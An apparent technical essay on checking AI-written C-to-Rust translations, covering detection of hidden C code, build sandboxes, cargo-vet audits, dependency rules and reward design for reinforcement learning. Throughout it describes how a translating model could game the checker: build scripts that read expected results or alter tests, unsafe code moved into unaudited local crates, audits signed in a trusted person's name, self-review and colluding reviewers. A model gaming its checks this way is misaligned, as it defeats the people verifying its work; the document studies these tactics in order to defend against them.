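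The table shows how each check would handle `pack.c` and two other ways of providing the same C code. In the first, `squeeze` includes an archive that its author has already compiled. In the second, it opens a shared library on the machine at run time.

| Check | `pack.c`, compiled during the build | Prebuilt `libpack.a` | Library loaded at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by file ending | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it |
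| `links` value | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Cargo's JSON messages | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it |
| Build without a C compiler | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
| List of shared libraries | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Symbol table | Finds it unless stripped | Finds it unless stripped | Shows only that the program can load libraries |
| Language in debug information | Misses it | Finds it only if the author kept the information | Misses it |
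| cargo-auditable | Lists `squeeze`, not the C | Lists `squeeze`, not the C | Lists `squeeze`, not the C |

Searching the files and reading Cargo's messages would together catch the first two cases, and both checks take little effort. To detect a library that the program loads at run time, the checker has to record which files the program opens during its tests. This would still miss a library that loads only in situations the tests don't cover.

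### Why the build needs a sandbox

Building the packages runs code from them, while copying, searching and describing them does not. Rust's *Explore sandboxed build scripts*, a plan for the language's developers, states that build scripts can do "literally anything", including using the network and running other programs. It compares a build script to an enormous unsafe block.

In the attack on `arrayref`, building an affected project was enough to run the malicious program, according to McCarthy and Read (2026) in *Rust Supply Chain Attack on arrayref*. They note that `proc-macro1` was the first dependency anyone had added to the crate in its ten years, and they found some version of `arrayref` in three-quarters of the environments where Rust was present. Aikido's *compromised rust crate onering performs code exfiltration* describes another attack, in which the build script sent the source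 code of the latest commit in the user's project to a remote server.

A translating model may write its own build script, which runs before the first test. If the expected results are on the same machine, the script can read and copy them into the program. It might also change the tests or replace the compiler. A participant in the forum thread *Sandbox build.rs (and possibly proc-macro) by providing a runner as env variable* warns that a build script can tamper with the output of other crates. The checker's findings from the build are therefore reliable only if build scripts cannot access the checker's files and tools.

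Cargo has no built-in sandbox for build scripts. The 2024 plan was to let users restrict each script's access to files, the network and other programs. One difficulty was that `-sys` packages need to search the machine for libraries and run compilers. In the thread *Build Security*, one participant wrote that Rust's developers had already accepted the idea and needed people to implement it. Another doubted that it was worth the effort, since sandboxing the build doesn't restrict the finished program. EuroRust's programme entry for *Supply Chain Attacks, and how to protect ourselves*, a talk due on 16 October 2026, still lists sandboxed build scripts among the things Rust needs to work on.

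Lib.rs' *build-wrap* (2024) describes a linker replacement that makes each build script run inside Bubblewrap, a Linux sandbox, or its macOS equivalent. But procedural macros run inside the compiler, so build-wrap doesn't sandbox them.

An acceptance check can avoid much of this difficulty because the checker controls the whole machine. The checker can install the tools that an approved project needs and run the entire build, including the compiler, in a disposable virtual machine. A participant in *Build Security* suggests giving the build no network access, no access to hidden files, and no permission to write outside the build folder. The expected test results should not be on that machine.

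The tests need a sandbox too. Pearce (2025), in *crates.io*, describes two malicious crates, `faster_log` and `async_println`, that searched files for cryptocurrency keys. People had downloaded them more than 8,400 times in total. Neither did anything harmful during the build, but both began searching when someone ran or tested a project that used them.

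## What does a cargo-vet audit establish?

A sandboxed build can reveal that a program contains unsafe Rust or C, but not whether that code is good. Someone has to read the code to judge that, and few projects have the resources to read all their dependencies. Mozilla's Cargo plugin, cargo-vet, lets developers record what they have read and reuse other people's records, which are called audits. According to *Cargo Vet*, the tool checks a project's third-party dependencies against these audits and fails if any dependency lacks one.

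### What an auditor signs

An audit is a short entry in a text file, `audits.toml`. Two entries for the invented crate `fastbits` might be:

```toml
[[audits.fastbits]]
who = "Ana Reyes <ana@example.com>"
criteria = "safe-to-deploy"
version = "0.9.1"

[[audits.fastbits]]
who = "Tom Lind <tom@example.com>"
criteria = "safe-to-deploy"
delta = "0.9.1 -> 0.9.2"
```

Reyes read all of version 0.9.1 and judged that it met the `safe-to-deploy` criterion. Lind read only the changes in 0.9.2 and judged that the crate still met it.

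Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines two standards. A crate is `safe-to-run` if a developer can compile, run and test it without unpleasant surprises, such as a program that reads private files or installs software. A crate is `safe-to-deploy` if it also won't introduce a serious vulnerability into production software that handles untrusted input. The auditor must read enough to understand how every unsafe block behaves and how the crate uses powerful functions, such as those that access files, but doesn't have to check all the logic.

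That makes an audit more informative than a count. If the earlier function `first_byte` lacked its test for empty input, the count would be the same, but an auditor should reject the function. `safe-to-deploy` still doesn't guarantee soundness, because it only says that code should "ideally" be fully sound, and auditors can make exceptions if they explain them in the entry's notes.

A project can also define its own criteria, such as a review of cryptographic code by designated experts. cargo-vet treats a criterion only as a label with a description. It can't check whether the auditor followed the description, and it doesn't verify who the auditor was. The `who` field is optional, and the tool normally fills it in from the developer's Git settings. In Chromium's *cargo-vet audits file*, some entries name "ChromeOS" or "Android Legacy" instead of a person.

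### How one dependency passes

By default, cargo-vet requires `safe-to-deploy` for packages that go into the finished program or help build it, and `safe-to-run` for packages that only the tests use. It reads the dependency graph from `cargo metadata` with all optional features turned on. Like cargo-deny, it does not compile any code.

Mozilla's *The Cargo Vet Algorithm* explains how the tool checks whether a crate passes. It builds a graph of the crate's versions, starting from an imaginary empty package. A full audit is a step from the empty package to the audited version, and an audit of changes is a step from one version to another. The crate passes if a path leads from the empty package to the version in use and every audit on that path certifies the required criterion.

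The error-handling library `anyhow`, which has hundreds of unsafe expressions, is a real example. The Chromium file contains a full audit of version 1.0.68 and four audits of later changes:

```text
(empty) -> 1.0.68 -> 1.0.70 -> 1.0.71 -> 1.0.72 -> 1.0.75
```

Suppose a project relies on this file and has no other audits of `anyhow`. If the project requires `safe-to-run`, version 1.0.75 passes. Version 1.0.69 fails because no audit step ends at that version, and 1.0.76 fails until someone audits the changes since 1.0.75. If the project requires `safe-to-deploy`, every version fails, because all five entries certify only `safe-to-run` and the absence of cryptography. If a list showed only that someone had audited `anyhow`, readers couldn't tell that these audits didn't require a review of its unsafe code.

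A step can also go from a newer version to an older one. The same file covers version 0.8.4 of `env_logger` through its differences from 0.9.3. Reading only the differences is quick, but a change in safe code can break an assumption that unsafe code elsewhere relies on. Mozilla therefore expects the auditor to learn enough about the unchanged code to be sure the crate still meets the criterion.

An auditor can also record a violation to state that certain versions fail a criterion. cargo-vet then reports an error if any audit or exemption contradicts the violation, even one that the project doesn't need. Since `safe-to-deploy` implies `safe-to-run`, a crate that fails `safe-to-run` can't have an audit for either, but a crate that fails only `safe-to-deploy` may still be `safe-to-run`. If two organizations disagree, they must resolve it themselves.

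### Passing without a review

When a developer sets up cargo-vet, the tool puts every existing third-party dependency on a list of exemptions. The next check succeeds and prints the number of exemptions, although nobody has read the exempted code. Mozilla designed it this way so that setup would take about five minutes and developers could work through the backlog later.

In the version graph, an exemption counts as a full audit. If a project exempts `fastbits` 0.9.1 and someone audits the ten-line change that produced 0.9.2, then 0.9.2 passes even though nobody has read the rest of the crate. The command `cargo vet regenerate exemptions` adds whatever exemptions the project needs to pass. An acceptance check therefore has to reject any exemption that the checker didn't approve, and it needs its own copy of the audit files because the model could edit the project's copy.

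A project can also trust a publisher, so that cargo-vet accepts every release of a given crate that the publisher's account makes before an expiry date, at most a year ahead. Mozilla calls this a heuristic, because the publisher may not have written or reviewed all the code. If the malicious version of `arrayref` came from its author's account, a project that trusted that account for `arrayref` would have accepted it. But `proc-macro1`, the new dependency that carried the attack, would still have needed its own audit or trust entry.

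A project can import audits from other organizations. In *Open sourcing our Rust crate audits* (2023), Google announced that it would publish the audits from its open-source projects. Imports aren't transitive, so a project that imports Google's audits doesn't automatically accept audits from everyone Google trusts. The two built-in criteria keep their meaning when a project imports them, but custom criteria have no effect until the project maps them to its own.

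### Fuchsia's scale of risk

`safe-to-deploy` combines all security problems in one yes-or-no judgment. Google's auditors therefore grade unsafe code separately, by the risk that it causes undefined behavior. Fuchsia uses this scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and Chromium describes the lower levels in a few words each:

| Level | Meaning | What the reviewer must judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No unsafe code | Whether the crate really has none |
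| 1 | Excellent soundness | Whether the unsafe code has exceptionally good documentation and justification, and avoids relying on undocumented behavior of the language or compiler |
| 2 | Average soundness, or negligible unsoundness | Whether any undocumented behavior it relies on is so widely used that changing it would disrupt much of the Rust community |
| 3 | Higher risk | Whether any practice it relies on, though discouraged, is unlikely to stop working |
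| 4 | Very high risk | Whether its other undocumented assumptions are acceptable, preferably with checks at compile time or before use |

For example, a crate is placed at level 3 if it converts a pointer to an integer and back in a way that loses track of which object the pointer may access. Rust discourages this, and Miri reports it. A level 2 crate may create a reference to uninitialized memory as long as nothing reads the memory through that reference.

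Fuchsia requires level 2 or better by default, and level 1 for cryptography and for privileged code that handles untrusted input. Crates at levels 3 and 4 need permission and a written reason. Any trusted Fuchsia developer can certify that a crate has no unsafe code, but only designated reviewers can assign the other levels. Google also has "thorough" versions of levels 1 and 2, for audits done by two experts in unsafe Rust.

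The scale measures risk, and each project decides how much to accept. Mozilla describes level 4 as a way to record that a crate is unacceptable, but Fuchsia sometimes permits it for raw bindings to C, such as `libc`. Chromium accepts `libc` without an audit because the Rust Project maintains it. Without an added exception, an acceptance check that copied Fuchsia's default would reject a translation of picoc that used `nix`, because `nix` depends on `libc`.

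### Chromium's review of unsafe code

Chromium's *unsafe Rust Guidelines* require a specialist to approve all unsafe Rust in the project, including code written by outsiders. The developer who submits a change marks each new or altered piece of unsafe code with a comment for the specialist. Small updates should get a response within one business day, but a new crate with many dependencies can take longer. Chromium therefore asks developers to prefer crates without unsafe code.

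Chromium requires third-party crates to pass cargo-vet, with criteria that depend on where it uses them. A crate in the browser process, which runs outside the sandbox that confines web pages, must be `safe-to-deploy` and at level 2 or better. Any cryptography it contains must have been reviewed by an expert. Chromium imports audits from Android, Fuchsia and other Google projects, and waives audits for crates from the Rust Project and for official operating-system bindings.

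Chromium considers it unrealistic to reread all of a crate's unsafe code after every update, so it asks reviewers only to watch for changes that might break that code's assumptions. According to Chromium's checklist for third-party crates, reviewers can also shorten a review by banning optional features that Chromium doesn't need, and they skip tests, benchmarks and examples.

### What auditors say about C

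Neither built-in criterion mentions C. A package whose bundled C had a serious vulnerability would fail `safe-to-deploy` if the auditor applied the criterion's first sentence literally. But the instructions are to examine unsafe blocks and powerful functions, so an auditor could follow them without opening a C file.

At least one auditor reviewed only a crate's Rust code and recorded this. The crate was `clang-sys`, which provides access to libclang, the compiler library that bindgen loads. In the note for version 1.6.0 in the Chromium file, the auditor wrote that "only the Rust code was looked at", not the libraries that the crate links to. The entries for `grpcio-sys`, which provides access to Google's gRPC communication library, certify `safe-to-run` but have no notes, so a reader can't tell whether anyone examined the native code.

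Legoktm's notes, *RustConf 24/Audit Rust dependencies*, summarize a discussion among Rust auditors at a 2024 conference. Someone asked whether anyone was auditing the C libraries that people depended on. The only answer in the notes is that auditors occasionally had to examine assembly code, possibly in `ring`. The notes also include a proposal for macros for calling C, which would let a reviewer check how a program used a library, assuming the library itself was sound.

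These notes suggest that a checker shouldn't assume an audit of a `-sys` crate covers the C library it binds to. The notes are brief and come from one session, so they don't rule out that some auditors review the C.

A project can fill this gap with a criterion of its own:

```toml
[criteria.native-code-reviewed]
description = """
The auditor has listed all C, C++, assembly and prebuilt code that this
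package can compile, include or load, and has either reviewed it or
confirmed that there is none.
"""
```

Existing audits don't certify this criterion, so someone would have to examine every dependency again. cargo-vet also has no way to approve a crate only when certain features are off. An auditor who approved `flate2` without its `zlib` feature could put that condition in the notes, but cargo-vet wouldn't enforce it. Participants in the 2024 discussion had the same problem with a crate that was acceptable only with a "no-unsafe" setting. cargo-deny can enforce the `flate2` condition by banning the `zlib` feature.

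### New crates in a translation

A language model that hides unsafe code in a new crate can avoid an audit altogether. cargo-vet treats local packages, Git repositories and private registries as the project's own code, which it trusts by default. Suppose the model moves its 400 lines of unsafe compression code out of `logpack`:

| Where the 400 lines go | What cargo-vet requires |
|---|---|
| A new local package, `logpack-raw` | Nothing |
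| The same new package in a Git repository | Nothing |
| The same new package on crates.io | An audit, exemption or trusted publisher |
| An altered local copy of `table` 2.0.0 | A decision on whether to treat the copy as third-party code |
| An altered copy of `table` 2.0.0 in a Git repository | The same decision |

cargo-vet asks for the decision in the last two rows because a crate with the same name and version exists on crates.io. If the project decides to treat the Git copy as third-party code, cargo-vet requires an audit of the published version and of all changes up to the exact commit. For a local copy, it has no hash to identify the contents, so it requires only an audit of the published version. The model's 400 lines then pass on the strength of an audit that someone did before they existed.

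If nobody has published version 2.0.1, the model could apparently avoid the decision too, by giving its local copy that number. cargo-vet should also accept the altered `vendor` folder from the previous section, because Cargo still reports those packages as coming from crates.io. The audits therefore mean little unless the translation also passes the earlier checks on local packages, Git sources and vendored files.

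An audit is far more useful for established crates. If `squeeze`, `fastbits` and `table` all have suitable audits and the exemption list is empty, the checker can confirm that someone has taken responsibility for each version. The model can't get that assurance for a crate it has just written, and people couldn't keep up with the new crates in a training run. During training, cargo-vet would mostly act as an allowlist of crates that people had already reviewed.

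### Coverage and effort

Sharing audits is worthwhile because projects often depend on the same crates. Mozilla compared the crates.io dependencies of three large projects and found 406 in Firefox, 357 in the Rust compiler, and 310 in wasmtime, a program for running WebAssembly. All three used 107 of these crates, and each project shared about half its dependencies with at least one of the others. Mozilla ignored version numbers, so sharing an audit might still require someone to read the differences between versions.

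These figures indicate how much work projects could share, not how much they have done. Mozilla's documentation doesn't give the number of crates that public audit sets cover. Counting the crate names in those sets would overstate the coverage, because the count would include `anyhow` and `flate2`, which are listed only as `safe-to-run` in the Chromium file.

Audits of the same kind can also differ in depth. In the 2024 discussion, a participant from a small team that works on SecureDrop, a system for anonymous sources to contact journalists, said they checked that the comment on a piece of unsafe code made logical sense. Google's reviewers read Microsoft's documentation to understand what the code called, and found a bug in the networking library `socket2` that way. A crate's size is a poor predictor of how long an audit takes. A Fuchsia reviewer spent longer on a complicated crate for asynchronous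 tasks than on crates ten times as large with more unsafe code.

Zoghbi and colleagues argue that cargo-vet helps people share audit results but doesn't make the code easier to review. They also criticize its entries as approvals with unstructured comments. In their audit of `hyper` and its dependencies, an average of 30.8 per cent of the potentially dangerous operations were safe only if the calling code used them properly. On average, 5.2 per cent of a crate's public functions passed such a condition on to other crates. A cargo-vet auditor can describe the condition in the notes, but the tool won't show it to someone who later calls the function.

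`rust-embed`, which builds files into a program, had a vulnerability of this kind. One of its packages had a function that read whatever file its caller named. Another package was supposed to restrict the path, but in debug builds it didn't do this properly, so the program could read files outside the permitted folder. An auditor who reviewed each package separately could easily miss the mistake, because the function that read the file was reasonable on its own.

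### May a model audit its own translation?

Mozilla acknowledges there is "no real way to check" an auditor's work, so it wants audits only from known individuals the organization trusts. It suggests asking whether the project would let that person review and accept a stranger's patch alone. The file format does not enforce this. The command that records an audit has one option to set the auditor's name and another to skip the confirmation prompt, so a model could certify a crate in a trusted person's name without opening the crate's code.

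cargo-vet does let organizations certify crates that they publish themselves. In Firefox's audit file, which Searchfox displays, one Mozilla employee certifies all releases of `cachemap2` that he publishes over nearly two years. Mozilla's justification is that an organization should already have reviewed its own code, so a second person has read every line. This doesn't apply to a crate that a model wrote a minute ago. If the same model then audits it, nobody else has read it, and any misunderstanding that produced a fault could also make the model overlook it.

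A separate language model could be a useful reviewer, since Momeu and Sen's language-model agents found faults that people had missed. A reported fault is easier to verify than an approval. If the model supplies a short safe Rust program that triggers undefined behavior, the checker can run it under a suitable tool and record a violation. If the model reports no faults, the checker can't determine whether the crate is sound or the review was poor.

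At a minimum, an independent reviewer must not have written the crate or gain from its acceptance, and the translator must not be able to instruct the reviewer or alter the audit. The reviewer must also see the exact files that the checker will build. Giving the reviewer a different name or prompt doesn't make it independent. In Reboot, for example, the manager agent could tell the testing and reviewing agents what to ignore. In reinforcement learning, a reviewer that shared the translator's reward would have an incentive to approve the translator's work.

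Mozilla may eventually let projects require audits from several organizations. That would help if each organization read the code separately, but two organizations that reviewed it with the same model might well miss the same faults.

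## Which unsafe or native dependencies should a translation be allowed?

For each dependency, a checker needs to ask separately whether the program's memory safety improved and whether the model translated the code it was given. An audit can give the checker good reason to believe that a crate's unsafe code is sound, but it doesn't settle the second question.

### Five dependencies of an image tool

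Suppose a model translates `picshrink`, an invented C program that makes small copies of pictures. The project contains 7,000 lines of C: 3,000 for decoding the program's own picture format, 2,000 in a copy of a public C library for reading GIF files, 1,200 for resizing and 800 for color conversion. The program also links to the copy of zlib installed on the machine to compress its output.

The model translates the decoder into safe Rust and submits it with five dependencies:

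| Dependency | What it is | Did memory safety improve? | Did the model translate the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `color-core` | The original color conversion in C, in a new local crate | No | No |
| `gifread` | A published binding that compiles the same GIF library | Hardly | No |
| `resize` | An existing Rust crate that replaces the resizing code | Yes | No |
| `flate2` with its `zlib` feature | A safe wrapper around zlib, which the C program already used | Not inside zlib | It didn't have to |
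| `fastbits` | A general-purpose crate with audited unsafe code, which the new decoder uses to read bits | Yes, if the audit is right | Yes |

The model has translated about 43 per cent of the project's C and replaced 17 per cent with third-party Rust, while the other 40 per cent is still C.

With `color-core`, the program still runs the same C, with the same faults. It may be slightly less safe than the original, because the new code that passes data between Rust and C can contain mistakes. Keeping C in a separate crate is reasonable as a temporary stage, as in IDEAS, if the checker counts those 800 lines as untranslated.

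`gifread` also runs the original C, though perhaps a newer version with some vulnerabilities fixed. *Crustify* describes safe bindings as an intermediate step that lets Rust programs use C code until someone translates it. Writing the bindings can take a lot of work. Crustify's agents needed about 52 hours and $2,308 to wrap 41.9 per cent of libgit2's public interface, and libgit2 was still in C afterwards.

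The C that remains in `gifread` is also risky because a GIF reader is a parser, which turns untrusted bytes into data that the program uses. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach (2026), a program manager at DARPA, calls parsers the outer edge of every program's attack surface and estimates that hand-written parsers in C and C++ are "(arguably)" the source of 80 per cent of published vulnerabilities. The model was therefore right to translate the decoder, but it left the other parser in C.

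The two questions have different answers for `resize`. Using a crate removes 1,200 lines of C, which helps a company that wants to get rid of its C, but in a translation benchmark it shows only that the model can find a suitable crate. The crate may also behave differently from the original. Okhravi and colleagues expect a translation to reproduce whatever the compiled C program reliably does, even when that results from undefined behavior, although they currently leave known cases of that kind out of the automatic score. A resizing crate that rounded colors differently would fail a test that compared exact output. Memory safety also improves only if the crate isn't a mechanical translation like `unsafe-libyaml`.

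The developers of `picshrink` didn't write zlib, so nobody asked the model to translate it. Replacing zlib would be a separate improvement, and an easy one here, because `flate2` uses a Rust library by default. *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries* (2026) describes a Go-to-Rust translator that routinely makes such replacements. Before translating, it matches each Go package with one Rust crate, using a language model's suggestions and a search of crates.io.

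`fastbits` is the easiest of the five to defend. The decoder's logic is in new safe Rust, and the low-level work is in a crate that people have reviewed. Microsoft's *Safety Guidelines* tell programmers to look for and prefer an established alternative before writing a new low-level abstraction in unsafe code. The difference between `fastbits` and `resize` is one of degree, since the C decoder must have had some code of its own for reading bits. One way to separate them is to ask whether the crate would be useful to programs that don't handle pictures.

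### Should a checker ban unsafe dependencies?

A strict ban would reject all unsafe code outside the standard library. The main argument for it is Arvinte and Cornelius's condition for memory safety, which covers a program and all its dependencies. Under a ban, the checker can test that condition without judging the quality of any unsafe code.

A ban may also change programmers' habits. In *Forbid unsafe code*, ralpha (2020) asked the developers of structopt, a library for reading command-line options, to forbid unsafe code even though the library contained none. ralpha argued that a small barrier makes programmers think twice before adding an unsafe line to save 0.1 milliseconds. In *[Pre-RFC] Cargo Safety Rails*, the participant who had worked with Safe Haskell reported that Safe Haskell had pushed package maintainers towards safer code.

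Another developer replied to ralpha that being too zealous against unsafe code does as much harm as being too lax about it. Such zeal could harm translated programs in several ways.

A ban may replace a well-tested crate with worse new code. Without `fastbits`, the model has to write its own bit reader. A post in the forum thread *Effect system for panics and transitive unsafe* predicts that bans will make library authors write "weird and inefficient code". In *Safe Library Imports*, Ixrec points out that nobody can rewrite all their dependencies from scratch.

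Supporters of a ban can reply that faulty safe code usually fails less dangerously. A bug in a safe Rust bit reader would garble a picture or stop the program, while one in the unsafe code of `fastbits` could corrupt memory. This is a good argument for an image tool, but it is weak for encryption, where a wrong result can expose secrets without any memory error. Microsoft's advice doesn't resolve this question, because it compares an established crate with new unsafe code, whereas a ban would lead to new safe code.

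A ban also rules out unsafe code that a program needs. Microsoft accepts three reasons for using it: new abstractions, speed, and calls to C or the operating system. *A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024) drew on interviews with 19 developers and a survey with 160 valid responses, and found that most participants used unsafe code to call foreign functions. ralpha gives the example of `colored`, a terminal text-coloring crate that contains unsafe code because it calls Windows functions. If a checker banned such crates, a model might leave out the features that need them, as Reboot's agents did with `fork`.

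The usual answer is to allow exemptions. *[Pre-RFC] Cargo Safety Rails* was intended to exempt carefully written C bindings from the start, and the list of exemptions was expected to show which dependencies deserved extra scrutiny. Another participant wanted crates to detect the ban and switch to slower safe code. Critics doubt that people would review the exemptions properly. The post in *Effect system for panics and transitive unsafe* predicts that they would approve crates on a hunch, and the 2024 study gives this some support, since its participants rarely audited their dependencies. But the objection is weaker for translation than for Rust programmers in general, because one organization can review a list of crates once and use it for thousands of translations.

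The last objection is that a ban gives false assurance. Safe Rust can still start other programs and write files. On Linux, a program with enough permission can even change its own memory by using safe functions to write to the special file `/proc/self/mem`. The critic who called the Cargo proposal "security theatre" added in *[Pre-RFC] Cargo Safety Rails* that people would be less likely to look for logic errors in code that had passed the check.

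A ban can still prevent accidental memory errors, as long as the checker doesn't rely on it for protection against anything else. Ixrec argues that no single set of threats is right for every program, so developers have to decide which ones matter to them. With model-written code, one threat is that a translation will start the original C program, as one of Reboot's did. The tests therefore need a sandbox with or without a ban.

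These arguments support a ban on unsafe code that the model writes, including code in any local crate, with an exception for the wrappers that a translated library needs. They don't support a ban on unsafe code in every published crate. In `picshrink`, a ban that broad would put `fastbits`, with its audited code, in the same category as `color-core`. Ixrec, who opposes a ban, still considers unsafe code a good guide to where to concentrate audits.

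### Only the native code that the original used

Unsafe Rust is only part of the problem, since most of what the model left untranslated in `picshrink` is C. A more specific rule deals with native code:

> The translated program may use native code only from libraries that the original program linked from outside its own source, and only for the same purposes.

The second half matters because a library often does more than one job. Suppose the C version of `picshrink` used zlib only to compress its output, and its decoder had its own decompression code. Without the second half, the model could call zlib's decompression function instead of translating that code.

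The checker should write down the permitted libraries before the translation begins. Building the original C program supplies most of the information. In the TRACTOR benchmark, for example, each project comes with a file that specifies how to build it. The checker can record the libraries that the linker uses and the functions that the program calls in them. For `picshrink`, the record might be:

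```text
Translate:           src/ and third_party/gifread/
External libraries:  zlib, the C standard library
Use of zlib:         compression only
```

The record lists a job and not exact function names because a safe wrapper may do the same job through different zlib functions.

The first difficulty is that C programmers often copy a library's source into their own project, as the developers of `picshrink` did with the GIF library. If they had linked to the copy installed on the machine instead, the rule would have allowed `gifread`, even though the program would have run the same C code. Somebody has to decide for each copied library whether the model should translate it.

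The C standard library causes the opposite problem, because nearly every C program links it. *Forcrat* (2025) explains that C2Rust keeps each call to a C standard library function instead of replacing it with a Rust equivalent. A program full of such calls would satisfy the rule, although the Rust compiler couldn't guarantee its memory safety. The checker should therefore allow a call to the C standard library only where Rust's own library has no equivalent.

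The rule can also reject an improvement. If a C program uses OpenSSL for encrypted connections, its translation might be safer with a Rust library built on `ring` instead. But `ring` contains C and assembly that the original didn't link, so the rule would reject it and allow OpenSSL. The checker could approve such substitutions in advance, much as the Go translator sets its list of matching crates before it starts.

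Finally, the rule doesn't restrict dependencies written entirely in Rust. It allows `resize`, but it would also allow a crate that the model made by running C2Rust on the GIF library.

### What four rules decide about picshrink

Suppose a checker applies four rules separately to the submission. The first allows only the standard library and enforces this by rejecting every downloaded package. The second is an allowlist of popular and audited crates that includes the four published ones here. The third allows at most 200 unsafe expressions across the dependency graph. The fourth is the rule on external libraries. The counts below are invented, and the count for `flate2` includes `libz-sys`.

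| Dependency | Standard library only | Allowlist | Unsafe expressions | Same external libraries |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| `color-core` | Accept | Reject | 4 | Reject |
| `gifread` | Reject | Accept | 90 | Reject |
| `resize` | Reject | Accept | 0 | Accept |
| `flate2` with `zlib` | Reject | Accept | 60 | Accept |
| `fastbits` | Reject | Accept | 150 | Accept |

The standard-library rule still allows the original C in a local crate unless the checker also bans native code there. It also makes the model write its own compression code, which the C program's developers never did.

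The allowlist rejects `color-core` because nobody has listed it. It accepts `gifread` because the crate is on a general list of good crates, which is the same whatever program the model is translating. `gifread` would be a reasonable choice for a program that had always used an external GIF library, but for `picshrink` it lets the model avoid translating 2,000 lines.

The total unsafe count is 304, so the third rule rejects the submission. The model could get below the limit by removing only `fastbits`, which would reduce the count to 154. The submission would then pass, even though it would still contain 2,800 lines of the project's C and would have lost the only crate with audited unsafe code.

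The rule on external libraries comes closest to a sensible result. It rejects the two dependencies that contain C the model should have translated, and it accepts zlib and `fastbits`. But it would accept `fastbits` without an audit, so the checker also needs the allowlist.

Whether to accept `resize` depends on the purpose of the translation. A company could allow it and test carefully for changes in behavior. A benchmark should either forbid it or report those 1,200 lines as replaced, so that readers don't mistake them for translated code.

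### Gates and graded penalties

In reinforcement learning, the checker also has to turn its findings into a reward. It can use a gate, which gives the lowest reward to any submission that breaks a rule, or a graded penalty, which grows with the amount of forbidden code.

Current training rewards use both methods for other faults. The reward in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds two scores. One is 1/(1 + *N*), where *N* is the number of compiler errors, so each error lowers it further. The other is the share of tests passed. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* uses a gate, giving any failed translation −1. Neither reward has a separate term for unsafe code or dependencies, although the second paper measures unsafe code when evaluating the finished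 model.

A safe wrapper around the original C could therefore get the maximum score of 2 under Feng and colleagues' reward. For repositories they can't run, they replace the test score with a measure of similarity to an existing Rust translation. A thin wrapper would probably score badly on that measure, but a good translation with a different structure might too.

Suppose a checker adds a graded penalty for C that the model should have translated:

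*R* = *p* − *wh*

Here *p* is the share of tests passed, *h* is the share of the original code that is still in C, and *w* is the weight of the penalty. If a full translation passes 80 per cent of its tests, its reward is 0.80. If the model then puts the most difficult tenth of the program back into C and every test passes, the reward is 1 − 0.1*w*. Hiding the C raises the reward if *w* is less than 2, because the penalty is then smaller than the 0.20 gained from the tests.

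This penalty encourages a model to hide small pieces of code that are hard to translate. In `picshrink`, those pieces might well be in the decoder, where a memory error would be most dangerous.

The checker may also miss some of the hidden C. If it detects the C with probability *d*, the average reward under the graded penalty is 1 − 0.1*wd*. Under a gate that gives −1 to any submission with forbidden C, the average is (1 − *d*) − *d*, or 1 − 2*d*:

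| Method | Chance of detection | Reward for full translation | Average reward for hiding a tenth in C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Penalty, *w* = 1 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Penalty, *w* = 3 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Penalty, *w* = 3 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Gate | 50% | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Gate | 5% | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The gate removes the incentive to hide code as long as the checker detects hidden code more than 10 per cent of the time. At a 50 per cent detection rate, the graded penalty would need a weight above 4 to do the same.

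Both research teams train with GRPO, in which a model makes several attempts at the same task. GRPO subtracts the average reward for those attempts from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the spread of the rewards. Training therefore encourages an attempt with hidden C whenever it scores above that average.

By the same calculation, if every attempt in a group gets −1, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about which attempt was better. A gate that rejected any unsafe code could easily have this effect early in training. It would also fail to reward partial reductions in unsafe code. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) reports 26 unsafe lines in its tool's version of one program, compared with 980 in C2Rust's version, and a gate at zero would give both the same reward.

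A false alarm also does more harm with a gate. If the checker wrongly rejected zlib, the model might learn to write its own compression code or leave compression out.

A gate therefore suits forbidden native code, unapproved packages and attempts to run the original program, because those rules can usually be exact and there is no good reason to break them. The unsafe Rust that remains in the model's own crates is better handled with a graded penalty, since less is usually better but zero may be impossible.

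### A proposed order of checks

The order below is a proposal, and its times are rough guesses. It puts the quick checks first, so that many bad submissions fail before the checker builds or tests them.

1. **Write the lists.** Before the translation starts, a person records which C the model must translate, which external libraries it may use and for what, and which crates are on the allowlist. This might take an hour or two for each project, mostly because of copied libraries, plus the time needed to audit any new crates.
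2. **Compare the dependency graph with the lists.** This takes seconds and runs none of the submitted code. In `picshrink`, it would find `color-core`, which isn't on the allowlist, and `gifread`, which contains a library that the model was supposed to translate.
3. **Search the source files for native code.** This covers both published and local packages and takes seconds or a few minutes.
4. **Build the program in a sandbox.** The checker forbids unsafe code in the local crates, with exceptions for any C interface, and compares the linked libraries with the list. This usually takes minutes.
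5. **Run the tests in a sandbox.** The machine shouldn't contain the original program, and the checker should record which other programs and libraries the translation opens. This takes minutes or hours, depending on the tests.
6. **Ask a person to read what remains.** The reviewer looks at the unsafe code in the local crates and at how much of the original each Rust dependency has replaced. This could take hours or days.

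A company would complete all six steps before it merged a translation. During training, the checker could run steps 2 to 5 on every attempt, since it has to compile and test each one anyway. People could review a small sample of the attempts.

The checker's developers can also estimate how likely it is to detect hidden C by planting submissions that contain some and counting how many pass. They should vary how they hide the C, because a checker that always finds C in a local crate may still miss a library that the program loads at run time.
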